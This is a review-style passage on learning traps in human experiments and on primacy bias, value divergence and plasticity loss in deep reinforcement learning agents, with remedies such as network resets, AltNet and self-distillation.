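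Participants play beekeepers who see one cartoon bee at a time and choose whether to approach or avoid it. The bees differ in their legs, wings, body pattern and antennae, each of which has two versions, making 16 kinds of bee. A bee is dangerous if it has one particular combination of two of these features, such as spots and antennae, and friendly otherwise. Approaching a friendly bee earns 1 point, approaching a dangerous one loses 3, and avoiding a bee earns nothing. Some participants receive feedback only on bees they approach, while others also receive it on bees they avoid.

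Someone who learns the full rule earns 12 points from each set of 16 bees. Someone who avoids every spotted bee earns 8, and so does someone who avoids every bee with antennae. Neither simple rule ever leads to a sting, so someone following either one gets no sign that it is wrong. The two simple rules are like two correlates that yield equal reward, except that in this task the full rule yields more.

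Fewer than 25% of Rich and Gureckis's participants learned the full rule when they received feedback only on the bees they approached. *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024) puts the figure at about 20%, with about 45% settling on a one-feature rule. Most people who received feedback on every bee learned the full rule. FORRT's *The limits of learning*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two successful replications. In one, the difference between the feedback groups was 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original.

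*The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015), a forerunner of that study, explained how the trap forms. A learner stung by a spotted bee with antennae may happen to notice the spots, and so start attending to body pattern and ignoring antennae. All spotted bees now look alike to the learner, and some of them sting, so the learner avoids them all and never discovers that the ones without antennae are friendly. Each kind of bee always gives the same result, so the trap doesn't depend on misleading luck, as the hot stove effect does.

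The researchers tested this account with a computer model that learns how much attention to give each feature. The model fell into the trap when it received feedback only on the bees it approached. It reached a perfect score with feedback on all bees, and the lasting bias disappeared when the researchers switched off attention learning. No trap formed when the model received the same amount of feedback as the trapped version but on randomly chosen bees. The trapped version therefore had enough data, but its choices determined which bees the data covered.

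Their experiment with 101 people gave a weaker result. In a final test without feedback, participants who had received full feedback chose correctly 81.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for those who had seen results only for bees they approached. The second group's choices also fitted a one-feature rule more closely. The two groups' average points did not differ significantly, partly because a few people with full feedback approached nearly everything.

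Early experience can determine whether someone falls into the trap and which rule they learn. In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) changed the order of the first 24 bees in a three-feature version of the task. In one condition, a single feature perfectly predicted danger among the first 18 bees. The next six were friendly bees that broke this pattern, but participants who already avoided bees with that feature would not find out that these were friendly. The remaining 72 learning trials were the same for everyone except for their random order.

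| Feedback | Order of the first bees | Share using a one-feature rule in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Only on approached bees | Random | 21.3% |
| Only on approached bees | One feature looks sufficient | 42.7% |
| On every bee | Random | 5.3% |
| On every bee | One feature looks sufficient | 8% |

Each group had 75 people. The misleading start also made participants more likely to use the one-feature rule it favoured. When feedback depended on approach, the misleading start narrowed their attention to one feature, as estimated from their choices with a model like the 2015 one. In a second experiment with abstract shapes, the misleading start again produced more one-feature rules. These results come close to showing directly that early data can determine which of two equally rewarding rules a learner adopts, and that the learner's later choices then keep that rule in place. The evidence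 that order matters more when feedback depends on choice is weaker. It consists of the percentages above and the attention estimates, because the statistical model that Liu and colleagues selected for rule use did not include an interaction between order and feedback.

*Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2025) reports five experiments on people caught in learning traps. More practice did little to free them. In one experiment, 19 trapped participants had a second set of 64 learning trials, and none learned the full rule. A programming error had even displayed running scores during the tests, from which they could have worked out what they were missing. Most trapped learners also stayed trapped after watching a partner follow the full rule. About a third escaped, although they saw only the partner's choices and not the results.

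Rich and Gureckis write that learning traps limit machines as well as people, but their evidence comes from human participants and a small model of human category learning. People generalise from a few bad outcomes and prefer simple rules, whereas a deep reinforcement learning agent makes small updates over millions of steps and usually keeps some randomness in its actions. The experiments show that the loop can work as described, but they are poor evidence of how often it traps a neural network.

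### When the loop corrects itself

A larger reward for B can reverse a preference for A, but only if the difference outweighs the agent's greater skill at A. In the model's first run, the agent succeeds at A 77% of the time after ten steps and at B 57% of the time, so B's reward would have to be about 34% larger than A's before the gradient favoured B. After twenty steps, it would have to be about 61% larger. A modest difference in reward that would have been enough to favour B at the start may therefore be too small later.

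In a maze, a nearer target has a small advantage of this kind. With a discount factor of 0.99, a target reached on the fourth move is worth about 8% more than one reached on the twelfth. An agent that can reach both reliably will learn to go for the nearer one. But an agent with the skills from the model's tenth step would do better on average by going for A, even when B is closer.

Continued exploration keeps the neglected skill improving. If the agent chooses its target at random in 10% of episodes, B gets at least 5% of the practice. With h = 0.2, the failure rate at B then falls by at least 1% per step and halves within about 70 steps. If B is the better target, the agent will eventually become good enough at it for the gradient to favour B, though a preference for A already close to 1 takes time to come down. If A and B give the same reward, exploration closes the gap in success and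 p stops rising, but nothing pushes p back towards one half.

Experiments with people also suggest that exploration can correct this. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* reports that young children explored more than adults in a task with a learning trap and understood its true structure better. Li and colleagues found that reversing the payoffs, so that most bees caused a small loss and a few gave a large gain, multiplied the odds of learning the full rule by about eight. They had expected this because losses attract attention and encourage people to explore. Another possible reason is that, under those payoffs, people who follow a one-feature rule keep running into its errors. Someone who approaches every spotted bee in search of the large gain is stung half the time, and so keeps seeing that spots alone are not enough to predict it.

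Designers can also require the agent to practise both skills. Suppose half the episodes offer only one target, A and B equally often. The agent then gets some practice at each whatever it prefers, and chooses between them only in the other half. In the model, a preference that starts at 0.55 reaches 0.62 after ten steps, compared with 0.86 without the single-target episodes, and the agent eventually masters both skills. The preference still grows in the meantime, because single-target episodes never penalise the agent for what it chooses when both targets are present. To remove the preference, training would need episodes in which choosing A over B reduces the agent's reward.

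## Overfitting to early data in networks that replay their experience

Training episodes that penalise a preference can remove it only if the network can still learn from them. Some agents lose that ability after training repeatedly on early experience stored in a replay buffer, and they stop improving even though the buffer holds the data they need. Nikishin and colleagues' primacy bias is the best-known example of this failure, but researchers disagree about what goes wrong inside the network.

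### Early records get the most use

Because a replay buffer fills gradually, an agent that samples it at random trains most often on its earliest records. Han, Zhou and colleagues (2020) calculated the size of this effect in *Regularly Updated Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithm*. In a run of one million steps, with one update per step and 128 draws per update, the agent draws each of its first 128 records about 1,147 times on average.

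A proof in *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (Kang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) implies that a higher replay ratio multiplies the draws of early and late records alike, so the proportion between them stays the same. But a higher ratio does make the network train more before it has varied data. Suppose an agent starts training at step 1,000, with 256 draws per update. By step 10,000, it will have drawn each of its first thousand records about 590 times at a replay ratio of 1, and about 18,900 times at a replay ratio of 32. The agent is then 1% of the way through a million-step run, and most of its buffer probably comes from a policy that cannot yet do the task.

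Extra updates help up to a point. In *AltNet*, Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2026) found that a standard agent's average return after 500,000 steps rose from 191 at a replay ratio of 1 to 255 at 4 and 294 at 8, then fell to 162 at 32.

The imbalance arises only while the buffer is filling. The usual buffer holds a fixed number of records, often a million according to *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, and once it is full, every new record gets the same expected number of draws before it leaves. But Han and colleagues point out that many experiments use a buffer large enough to hold the whole run, and even a smaller one has to fill first.

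However, oversampling of early records cannot be the whole explanation. Nikishin and colleagues also tested DrQ, an algorithm that learns from images. It kept only its latest 100,000 records, yet it also did better when they periodically reset part of its network.

### Priming and the data swap

Nikishin and colleagues ran their two central experiments with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used off-policy algorithm, on quadruped-run, a task in which a simulated four-legged robot has to run. SAC trains a critic, which estimates the value Q(s,a) of each action, and an actor, which is the policy and learns to choose actions with high estimated values.

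The first experiment, heavy priming, tested an extreme case of early overfitting. The agent collected 100 records and then made 100,000 updates on them before taking another step. With batches of 256, that would be about 256,000 draws per record. The agent then trained normally, with one update per step, but it had still not recovered after almost a million new steps. By then the original records made up only about 0.01% of its buffer and it rarely trained on them, so the lasting harm must have come from their earlier effect on the weights and from the poor data that the damaged policy went on to collect.

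The researchers acknowledge that nobody would train an agent like this in practice. Heavy priming shows that early training can do lasting damage, but it can't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

The second experiment, the data swap, used a more realistic nine updates per step, and the agent again performed poorly. The researchers then gave the failing agent's buffer to the same kind of agent with fresh weights. Averaged over ten runs, the fresh agent's returns rose quickly and approached the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected data that a network could learn from, although the fresh agent also added its own experience.

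Besides fresh weights, the new agent had the advantage of starting with a large and varied buffer, so it never trained intensively on just a few records. The failing agent had trained on much the same data, but in the order it arrived. An unlucky set of initial weights is a less likely explanation for its failure, because resetting networks during training helped even when the researchers used the same random seed for the new weights.

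A third case involved a sparse-reward task in which a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it, and the agent receives a reward only when it succeeds. A DrQ agent made no progress, even though about 2% of the trajectories in its buffer had reached the goal. Unlike the bandit agents, which got stuck because they never tried the better arm or tried it too rarely, this agent found the reward repeatedly but learned nothing from it.

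Nikishin and colleagues suggest that the critic had settled on a degenerate solution because it learned mostly from its own outputs. A critic's training target is

r + γQ(s′,a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action the policy would choose there. A critic that predicts zero everywhere matches this target perfectly on every record without a reward, because both sides are then zero. If nearly all records have no reward, the few that do may not be enough to pull the critic out of this solution. The evidence is a single example run, though the researchers say that such failures were frequent. An agent with resets learned a nearly optimal policy.

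From these experiments they concluded that the primacy bias is a failure to learn from data, not a failure to collect them. They also say the harm compounds because an agent that performs badly collects poor data, which make recovery harder. The two claims are compatible. Damage to the network can come first, and the poor data the agent then collects can add to it while still being good enough to train a fresh network. How far the data deteriorate probably depends on the task.

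### Diverging value estimates

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) found that critics trained with many updates could be very wrong even on their own training records, because their value estimates kept growing. Overfitting may be the wrong name for this problem, since an overfitted critic would be accurate on its training records and inaccurate elsewhere.

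They repeated the priming experiment on a simpler task, in which a simulated finger spins an object. The agent collected 1,000 random records and then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on them. With more priming, value estimates grew larger and learning started later. Many runs eventually learned, but a few got stuck. These results don't directly contradict the permanent failure that Nikishin and colleagues saw, since the task was different and the agent had ten times as many records.

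Hussing and colleagues think that the divergence starts with actions the agent has never tried. The current policy chooses the action a′ in the critic's target, and this action may not appear in the buffer. If it doesn't, the critic's value for it is a guess. Because the actor is trained to choose actions with high estimated values, it tends to choose those whose values are overestimated. The overestimate enters the target and raises the value of the recorded action. A network gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so this also raises the value of the untried action, and the next target is higher still.

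A simplified calculation, which is not from the paper, shows when such an error grows. If an error of x in the value of the recorded action produces an error of gx in the value of the untried one, each round of updating multiplies the error by γg. With γ = 0.99 and g = 1, the error shrinks by 1% per round. With g = 1.02, it grows by about 1% per round and after a thousand rounds is about 17,000 times its original size.

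An agent that kept acting could try the overrated action and correct the mistake, as in Ostrovski and colleagues' account of how agents learn from their own data. But during priming, the agent makes all its updates without taking a step. An agent with a high replay ratio makes many updates between steps, so its errors can grow further before new data can correct them.

Hussing and colleagues tested this account with two changes to training. When they pushed the actor towards actions in the buffer during priming, the values still diverged, but much less. They also changed the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The usual optimiser, Adam, scales its steps using running averages of past gradients and of their squares. In networks with a smoother activation function, the divergence almost disappeared with an optimiser that lacked the average of squares, and it was even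 larger with one that kept only that average. Both the overestimated actions and the optimiser therefore contribute to the problem.

To fix this, they limited the size of the critic's features, which are the outputs of its last hidden layer. They divided each feature vector by its length, so that it always had length 1 and only the final layer set the scale of the values. Values no longer diverged during priming, and the agent began learning as soon as normal training resumed. The values were also about the right size. Rewards in these tasks lie between 0 and 1, so with a discount factor of 0.99 no true value can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

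The same change worked in ordinary training. On 15 control tasks, with 8 or 32 updates per step, agents with normalised features did significantly better than standard agents without resets. With 8 updates per step, their average performance was comparable to that of standard agents with resets and 32 updates per step. The size of this improvement suggests that early overfitting did not cause most of the failures, because the change keeps the agent's early data and never resets the network.

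Values can also diverge later in training. In five runs of a humanoid running task at 32 updates per step, they diverged at different times, some well after the start. Hussing and colleagues infer that divergence depends on how well the data cover the possible situations and actions, not on how much experience the agent has. Early data are usually narrow, which would explain why divergence often starts early. Hussing and colleagues also noticed that divergence was much more likely where early rewards were small and uninformative. Many updates did almost no harm on some tasks, while on others the values diverged even at one update per step.

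In the hardest tasks, which use a simulated dog, the data are also inadequate. Standard SAC with resets did no better than a random policy, while an agent with normalised features performed very well at one update per step. After a reset, a network learns afresh from the data in its buffer, and Hussing and colleagues suggest that this works only if the agent earned some reward before the reset.

Value divergence does not explain all of the failure. The normalised agents did slightly worse at 32 updates per step than at 8. Resetting only the actor made up much of the difference, and resetting the critic as well helped further. Hussing and colleagues therefore call divergence a major cause of failure but allow that there may be others. Nikishin and colleagues had also seen divergence, and in one of their runs the predicted values had not returned to normal after hundreds of thousands of steps.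 The dispute is mainly about how much of the primacy bias divergence explains.

Kang and colleagues trained SAC agents with ten updates per step and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals within each layer, and measured the critic's error across the whole buffer every 100,000 steps. Without resets, the critic still fitted its data badly after millions of updates, which looks more like the failure to fit that Hussing and colleagues describe than like overfitting. With resets, the error was lower overall but rose on the newest data as training went on. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent was still overfitting to old data. But the values the critic estimates grow as the agent improves, so a critic with the same relative accuracy on all the data would also make larger errors on recent data.

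### Inactive units, growing weights and lost rank

Other researchers attribute the problem to plasticity loss, a decline in a network's ability to fit new targets during training. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), one way to measure this loss is to test how well a trained network can fit new random labels. Because these labels are unrelated to the original task, a poor fit suggests a problem with the network rather than with the data the agent collected. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for plasticity loss.

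The simplest explanation is that some of the network's units stop responding. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their total input is negative. While a unit outputs zero, no gradient reaches its incoming weights, so a unit that outputs zero for every input cannot recover through training. Researchers call a unit dormant if almost no inputs activate it. Sokar and colleagues first described the accumulation of dormant units in deep reinforcement learning in 2023, according to *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026). Researchers can test whether dormant units matter by giving them new weights and seeing whether learning improves.

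Dormant units can build up without a replay buffer. *PRIME* (2026), a paper on training drones to provide emergency communications, reports that the share of dormant units rose to 40–45% in agents trained with a multi-agent version of PPO, even when the task stayed the same. PPO discards its data after each round, so those agents could not have overtrained on old records. The maze agents also learned with PPO, so this form of the network loop could in principle affect them too.

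But the share of dormant units predicts performance poorly. In the same paper, two methods that used resets kept this share at about 10–18%, yet the return of one of them dropped abruptly.

Growing weights can slow learning even when every unit is active. In a network with normalisation layers, multiplying the weights by some number c can leave the output unchanged. The gradient then becomes c times smaller, while the weights are c times larger, so a step of ordinary gradient descent changes the weights by a proportion c² times smaller. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, express this as an effective learning rate:

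η / ‖θ‖²

Here η is the learning rate that the designer sets and ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights. Adam largely removes the gradient's size from its steps, so its effective rate is η / ‖θ‖. If the weights grow tenfold, the effective rate falls by a factor of 100 for ordinary gradient descent and by a factor of 10 for Adam. *SingularClip* (2026) explains that weights tend to grow during training and that the effective rate can eventually fall so low that learning stalls. Researchers can test this by holding the size of the weights constant and checking whether the network keeps learning.

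The third mechanism is a loss of feature rank. A critic's last hidden layer may have 256 units, but if many of them carry the same information, the network can distinguish fewer situations than its size suggests. Effective rank counts how many independent directions the features really use. Researchers record the features for many inputs in a matrix, calculate its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on (the strength of each direction, from largest to smallest), and find the smallest k for which

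(σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (the sum of all the singular values) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is a small threshold. Hussing and colleagues compared effective rank with value estimates in three agents after 75,000 priming updates. Rank fell as the values diverged. Agents could regain it from new data unless it had fallen too far, in which case they had trouble learning again. They offer this as a possible reason why the primed agent in Nikishin and colleagues' experiment never recovered.

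These measures don't always agree. In *PRIME*, the agents with the most dormant units had a higher effective rank (about 9–10, compared with 7), which the paper attributes to noise from the dormant units. *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) compared several measures in networks that learned a series of image-classification tasks. Effective rank put the training methods in the right order on one benchmark, but a measure based on the largest singular value of each layer's weights was less consistent. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that the precise cause of plasticity loss is still unknown. They cite earlier work showing that, for each proposed sign of plasticity loss, one can construct cases where its link with learning disappears or reverses.

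### A network that stops changing its features

A network can also keep reducing its training error without replacing what it learned first. Lyle and colleagues argue that this happens when its features stop changing. The network then fits new data by adjusting how it combines its old features, even if those features suit only the early data. Lyle and colleagues use "primacy bias" more broadly than Nikishin and colleagues did, for any case in which early training data make a network generalise worse later.

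They compare the primacy bias with grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, learns a rule that works on new ones. They suggest that in both cases the network has to replace unsuitable features, which come from the random initial weights in grokking and from earlier training in the primacy bias.

To measure feature change, they recorded a hidden layer's outputs for a fixed set of inputs at two points in training. One measure tracks which inputs produce similar outputs, and the other tracks which units are active for each input. If both barely change while the error falls, the network is fitting the data without learning new features.

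Lyle and colleagues then tested whether raising the effective learning rate would make a network's features start changing again. They trained a small network to add modulo 117, using a fifth of all possible sums. These networks usually memorised their training sums within a thousand steps, but did not learn to solve new ones if the learning rate was too low. Raising the rate to 0.01 made the features change and the network generalise, even after several hundred thousand steps at a low rate, but raising it only to 0.001 did not.

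A second experiment tested features learned from earlier data. The researchers trained image classifiers on 10%, 50% or 100% of a dataset for 70 passes, then on the full dataset for 70 more. Networks that start with a small part of the data usually end up less accurate on new images than those trained on all of it from the start. This gap disappeared when the researchers kept the weights from growing and raised the learning rate again for the second phase. When weights could grow freely, updates of similar size changed the features less. The number of inactive units did not reliably predict the gap, since networks that had started with less data could have relatively more inactive units without generalising much worse.

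The reinforcement learning results are less clear. Lyle and colleagues trained two kinds of agent on Atari games, with either one update per step (which they call the high ratio) or one update every four steps (the low ratio). Even their high ratio is far below the 8 or 32 updates per step in Hussing and colleagues' experiments. At the high ratio, repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate improved scores in several games but made learning unstable in others. The agents did much better when the researchers stopped after ten cycles and then kept the rate low. At the low ratio, repeated cycles generally led to about the same final score as a single gradual decrease in the rate. The scores alone don't prove that agents improved by replacing early features, because the learning rate affects many other parts of training.

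This mechanism could also cause an agent to keep a proxy goal. If an agent learns to detect a target by its colour and the agent's learned features then stop changing, later mazes that separate colour from shape may not change what it pursues. Value divergence would be more likely to leave the agent unable to pursue any goal. These links to proxy goals are conjecture, because none of these experiments measured which of several reward correlates an agent followed.

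### Plasticity loss in noisy environments

Real robots have imperfect sensors and motors, and the resulting noise should make relying too heavily on early data more harmful. Random errors average out if the agent gives equal weight to all its records, but not if a few early ones dominate. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) investigated this in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* by training SAC agents for a million steps on three simulated tasks: a walking humanoid, the four-legged runner from Nikishin and colleagues' experiments, and an easier two-legged runner. They added noise to either the agent's observations or its actions, and compared standard agents with agents that had layer normalisation, periodic resets, or both.

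They also tested each critic's plasticity during training. For each input x, they set a new target

y = f(x) + sin(ε)

where f(x) is the network's current output and ε is a random number between 0 and 2π. After a fixed number of training steps on these targets, they calculated

plasticity = (error before − error after) / error before

A score of 1 means the network learned the new targets completely, and 0 means it made no progress. Because the targets stay close to the network's current output, the error before training is roughly the same each time, so scores from different stages are comparable.

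Plasticity loss was greatest very early in training. The researchers tracked it on the two harder tasks, with strong observation noise and four updates per step, and noise made the early loss worse. In agents with resets, plasticity fell again after each reset, but by less each time. Since the buffer is larger and more varied at each successive reset, this fits the idea that narrow early data cause much of the loss. It doesn't prove it, because the quality of the data was also improving.

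Resets helped on the two harder tasks, and their advantage grew as observation noise increased. Layer normalisation alone mainly prevented value divergence and still allowed some plasticity loss. Surprisingly, combining the two methods worked less well than resets alone at all three levels of observation noise, in results pooled across the three tasks. With resets alone, plasticity loss between resets eventually became negligible, but with both methods it continued slowly. Under action noise, resets still outperformed standard SAC, but their advantage didn't grow with the noise, and the combination did better than resets alone.

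The tasks also differed in why agents failed. On the four-legged runner, most agents that did no better than random had lost nearly all their plasticity, and the standard agent's values diverged greatly under strong observation noise. This supports Hussing and colleagues' explanation on the task where Nikishin and colleagues first demonstrated priming. On the humanoid, values did not diverge comparably, and agents often failed under strong noise after losing only a little plasticity. On the easier runner, noise left agents with more plasticity on average, and agents with more plasticity did slightly worse.

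Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that, for SAC in noisy environments, keeping value estimates stable matters more than preventing overfitting to early records. Overfitting and gradual plasticity loss tended to reduce performance slowly, while divergence could end learning. They used only five seeds per setting and did not test directly whether early noisy records had biased the agents. They believe that plasticity loss and poor learning reinforce each other on the harder tasks, but they found only a correlation. A failing agent might instead lose plasticity because its own data have become monotonous. Repeating the data swap at each noise level would help separate these explanations.

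## Network resets and other remedies

In the data swap, Nikishin and colleagues showed that a fresh network could learn from a failing agent's experience. In the same 2022 paper, they proposed applying this idea during training through resets, which periodically give the agent new random weights and let it relearn from its replay buffer. Most later remedies either build on resets or try to avoid their side effects.

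### How a reset works

The procedure adds very little to ordinary off-policy training:

1. The agent trains as usual for a fixed interval, such as 200,000 steps.
2. The training program gives some or all of the network's layers new random weights. It does the same for any target networks, which are slowly updated copies that some algorithms use to calculate training targets.
3. It clears the optimiser's running averages for those layers.
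4. It leaves the replay buffer untouched.
5. Training resumes immediately, with the usual number of updates per step and no extra practice before the agent acts.

Clearing the running averages makes almost no difference, because Adam forgets old gradients within about a thousand updates anyway.

Performance drops after a reset but can recover quickly. On a task where a simulated cheetah runs, an agent making 32 updates per step returned to its previous level within a few thousand steps. If recovery takes 3,000 steps, the new network makes 96,000 updates in that time. With 200,000 stored records and 256 drawn per update, it trains on each record about 120 times. Only about 1.5% of the records date from after the reset, so the agent relearns almost entirely from old experience.

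When Nikishin and colleagues also emptied the buffer at each reset, the agent lost this fast recovery. It had to learn almost from scratch and performed much worse. Returning the reset layers to their original weights worked almost as well as drawing new ones, which suggests that the buffer's contents matter more than the particular starting weights.

### Three recipes

Nikishin and colleagues adapted the method to three algorithms. SPR learned to play Atari games from images and also trained its network to predict its own future features. SAC and DrQ learned to control simulated robots in the DeepMind Control Suite, SAC from measurements such as joint positions and DrQ from images.

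| Algorithm | Tasks | Layers reset | Steps between resets | Records in the buffer | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | Last of 5 | 20,000 | All | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | 10 control tasks | All | 200,000 | All | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | 19 control tasks | Last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | Latest 100,000 | 569 | 762 |

The scores are interquartile means. To calculate one, researchers pool the runs from all tasks and seeds, discard the best and worst quarters, and average the rest. This stops a few extreme results from dominating. On the control tasks, the score is the return, which can be at most 1,000. For Atari, each game's score is first rescaled:

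(agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

A random player therefore scores 0 and the human reference player scores 1. The Atari benchmark, Atari 100k, allows only 100,000 steps per game, or about two hours of play.

The 95% confidence intervals with and without resets overlap for SAC (549 to 753 with resets, 389 to 609 without) but not for SPR or DrQ. Resets lowered SPR's average score in at least eight of the 26 games, including Pong, where it fell from 2.1 to −9.0.

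The best number of layers to reset depends on the task. Resetting all of SPR's layers clearly hurt its performance on Atari, while for DrQ on control tasks, resetting only the last layer worked slightly less well than resetting three. The researchers suggest that much of what an Atari agent has learned is in its features, and that features are easier to relearn in the control tasks. Randomly resetting each weight in the network with 50% probability worked no better than resetting the last layers, and sometimes worse.

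Other standard remedies for overfitting did not work. Penalising large weights reduced SAC's score from 501 to 412, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced it to 219. After heavy priming, the agent did not recover with any of the 11 weight-penalty strengths tested.

### Resets and the replay ratio

Resets helped most when agents made many updates per step. The next table gives SAC's interquartile mean at different replay ratios, with the other settings unchanged.

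| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

At one update per step, resets made the agent worse, probably in part because it recovered slowly. If a reset network needs 96,000 updates to regain its performance, recovery takes 3,000 steps at 32 updates per step but 96,000 steps at one update per step, which is nearly half the time until the next reset.

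Resets improved SAC's overall result from 501 to 656, with each version at its best settings. The best replay ratio was 1 without resets and 9 with them. Much of the gain therefore came from resets allowing extra updates without the usual harm.

Resets also helped more when training targets were noisier. An n-step target adds the rewards from the next n steps to the network's estimate of the rest, so it gets noisier as n grows. Resets improved SPR by up to 40% with n = 20, but not at all with n = 3.

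In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier* (2023), D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues used resets to train agents with about ten times the usual number of updates. They argue that when the replay ratio (the number of updates per step) is high, a network can lose its ability to learn before the agent has collected enough data. They therefore reset the network more often at higher replay ratios. Their version of SAC, SR-SAC, used a replay ratio of 32 and reset every weight, according to *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024).

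Their Atari agent, SR-SPR, handled replay ratios of up to 16. It reset its later layers completely but moved the earlier, image-processing layers only part of the way towards random values:

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × random weight

with α = 0.2. SR-SPR scored 0.631 on Atari 100k, compared with 0.337 for SPR, in figures collected by Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*. They built their own agent, BBF, on SR-SPR and kept its schedule of one reset every 40,000 updates. That means a reset every 20,000 steps at a replay ratio of 2, but every 5,000 steps at BBF's ratio of 8.

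BBF scored 1.045, slightly above the human reference, although it beat the human in only 12 of the 26 games. It used a much larger network and stronger resets, with α = 0.5. After each reset, it began with 10-step targets and a low discount factor, which speed up early learning, then gradually changed both over the next 10,000 updates. Removing the resets clearly reduced its score. Enlarging SR-SPR's network alone made that agent worse, so the extra size helped only in combination with the other changes.

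The benefit of resets may not last in longer training. Schwarzer and colleagues also trained SPR and SR-SPR for a million steps on 55 games, with two updates per step, and SR-SPR's lead disappeared. Perhaps SPR learned more slowly and caught up without resets. But both agents had nearly stopped improving, so something that resets do not fix may have limited them both.

### Replacing or adding only some units

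Resetting a whole layer discards useful units along with damaged ones. ReDo resets only units that have stayed inactive, but choosing the right units is difficult. One method's return dropped abruptly even though its network had few dormant units, which *PRIME* attributes to resets that disrupted useful features. A version that also filtered units by the gradients reaching them avoided the drop.

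Plasticity injection, which Nikishin and other researchers proposed in 2023, adds new weights without discarding what the network has learned. It freezes the old layers near the output and trains new ones beside them. To keep the network's output unchanged at first, it subtracts a frozen copy of the new layers:

output = old(x) + new(x) − new₀(x)

Here new₀ is the copy, which keeps the new layers' starting weights. The last two terms cancel until training changes the new layers, so performance does not collapse. But the old layers still contribute to every output, and the new layers have to learn to correct any mistakes the old ones make.

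Kang and colleagues use a simpler form of expansion in their algorithm, Forget and Grow. The critic starts with two blocks of layers and gains a third after 50,000 updates and a fourth after 200,000. The new blocks have never trained on early records. In tests on four tasks, critics that grew did better than critics of a fixed size, including ones that were as large from the start. They also had fewer dormant units, and the share of dormant units fell sharply each time a block was added. The algorithm still resets the whole critic seven times, starting it again at two blocks each time.

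### Avoiding the collapse after a reset

A temporary collapse does little harm in a simulation, but a real robot that suddenly loses the ability to walk could damage itself or hurt someone. Nikishin and colleagues suggested training the new network on the buffer for a while before it acts, or gradually mixing its actions with those of the old one.

A reset ensemble keeps several networks and resets one at a time. As Maheshwari and colleagues describe the method, each network proposes an action, and the critic of the least recently reset network weights the proposals by their estimated value. This makes it less likely, but not impossible, that a recently reset network will control the agent, and performance still drops after a reset.

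Maheshwari and colleagues' own method, AltNet, keeps untrained networks from acting. It trains two networks from a shared replay buffer, but only one of them acts. At fixed intervals, the training program resets the active network and the two exchange roles. With one update per step, the interval was 100,000 steps, so a reset network trained for that long before it took control.

The experiments compared the methods on four simulated robot tasks, with SAC as the base algorithm. The next table gives the average return over all of training, so temporary drops in performance lower an agent's score.

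| Method | 1 update per step | 4 updates per step |
|---|---|---|
| SAC without resets | 430 | 409 |
| Standard resets | 467 | 565 |
| Reset ensemble | 510 | 585 |
| AltNet | 543 | 617 |

AltNet's advantage over SAC is large, but its advantage over the reset ensemble is less certain. AltNet clearly beat the ensemble on the cheetah task, while on the hopper, a one-legged robot, their confidence intervals overlapped at both replay ratios. The paper also reports two AltNet averages for the hopper at one update per step, 249 in the main results and 216 in the appendix.

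The passive network's success is surprising because Ostrovski and colleagues' passive Atari agents usually failed. Each of those agents learned from a single active agent, whereas AltNet's buffer contains the experience of a series of networks, and each passive network soon starts acting and can correct its errors. Either difference might explain the result, as might the easier control tasks.

Further tests ruled out two other explanations for AltNet's performance. It did about as well when the researchers shrank its two networks to the combined size of a single SAC network, and using four networks brought no improvement. On the four-legged runner, however, performance fell when they cut the buffer from a million records to 400,000, or when they stopped the resets after 400,000 steps, by which time the agent had learned most of the task.

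The decline suggests that networks also lose plasticity later in training. If narrow early data were the only cause of the damage, an agent should need no more resets once its buffer is varied. Nikishin and colleagues found a similar pattern with DrQ. The first reset usually helped most and was enough on some tasks, but others required repeated resets.

This makes it hard to choose when to reset. Resets too close together leave the network little time to use what it has relearned, while long intervals allow more damage to build up. Nikishin and colleagues recommend three to ten resets per run. Kang and colleagues reset at 15,000, 50,000 and 100,000 steps, then at longer intervals up to 800,000. Both groups set their schedules in advance. A schedule that responds to signs of damage would be more flexible, but it would need a more reliable sign than existing measures of plasticity loss.

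### Agents without a replay buffer

On-policy agents, such as the PPO agents in the maze, have no old records to relearn from, so resetting the whole network erases everything they have learned.

One solution is to train a newly initialised network to imitate the old one, a process called distillation, and then replace the old network with it. Igl and colleagues published this method in 2021 as ITER. In *Eliminating Primacy Bias in Online Reinforcement Learning by Self-Distillation* (2024), Li, Shi and colleagues repeat distillation at regular intervals and report higher scores, reached sooner, on Atari 100k and the DeepMind Control Suite. They argue that distillation filters out the old policy's biases. It could plausibly remove defects that do not affect the network's behaviour, such as dormant units, but the new network also learns to imitate any bias that shows in the old policy's actions.

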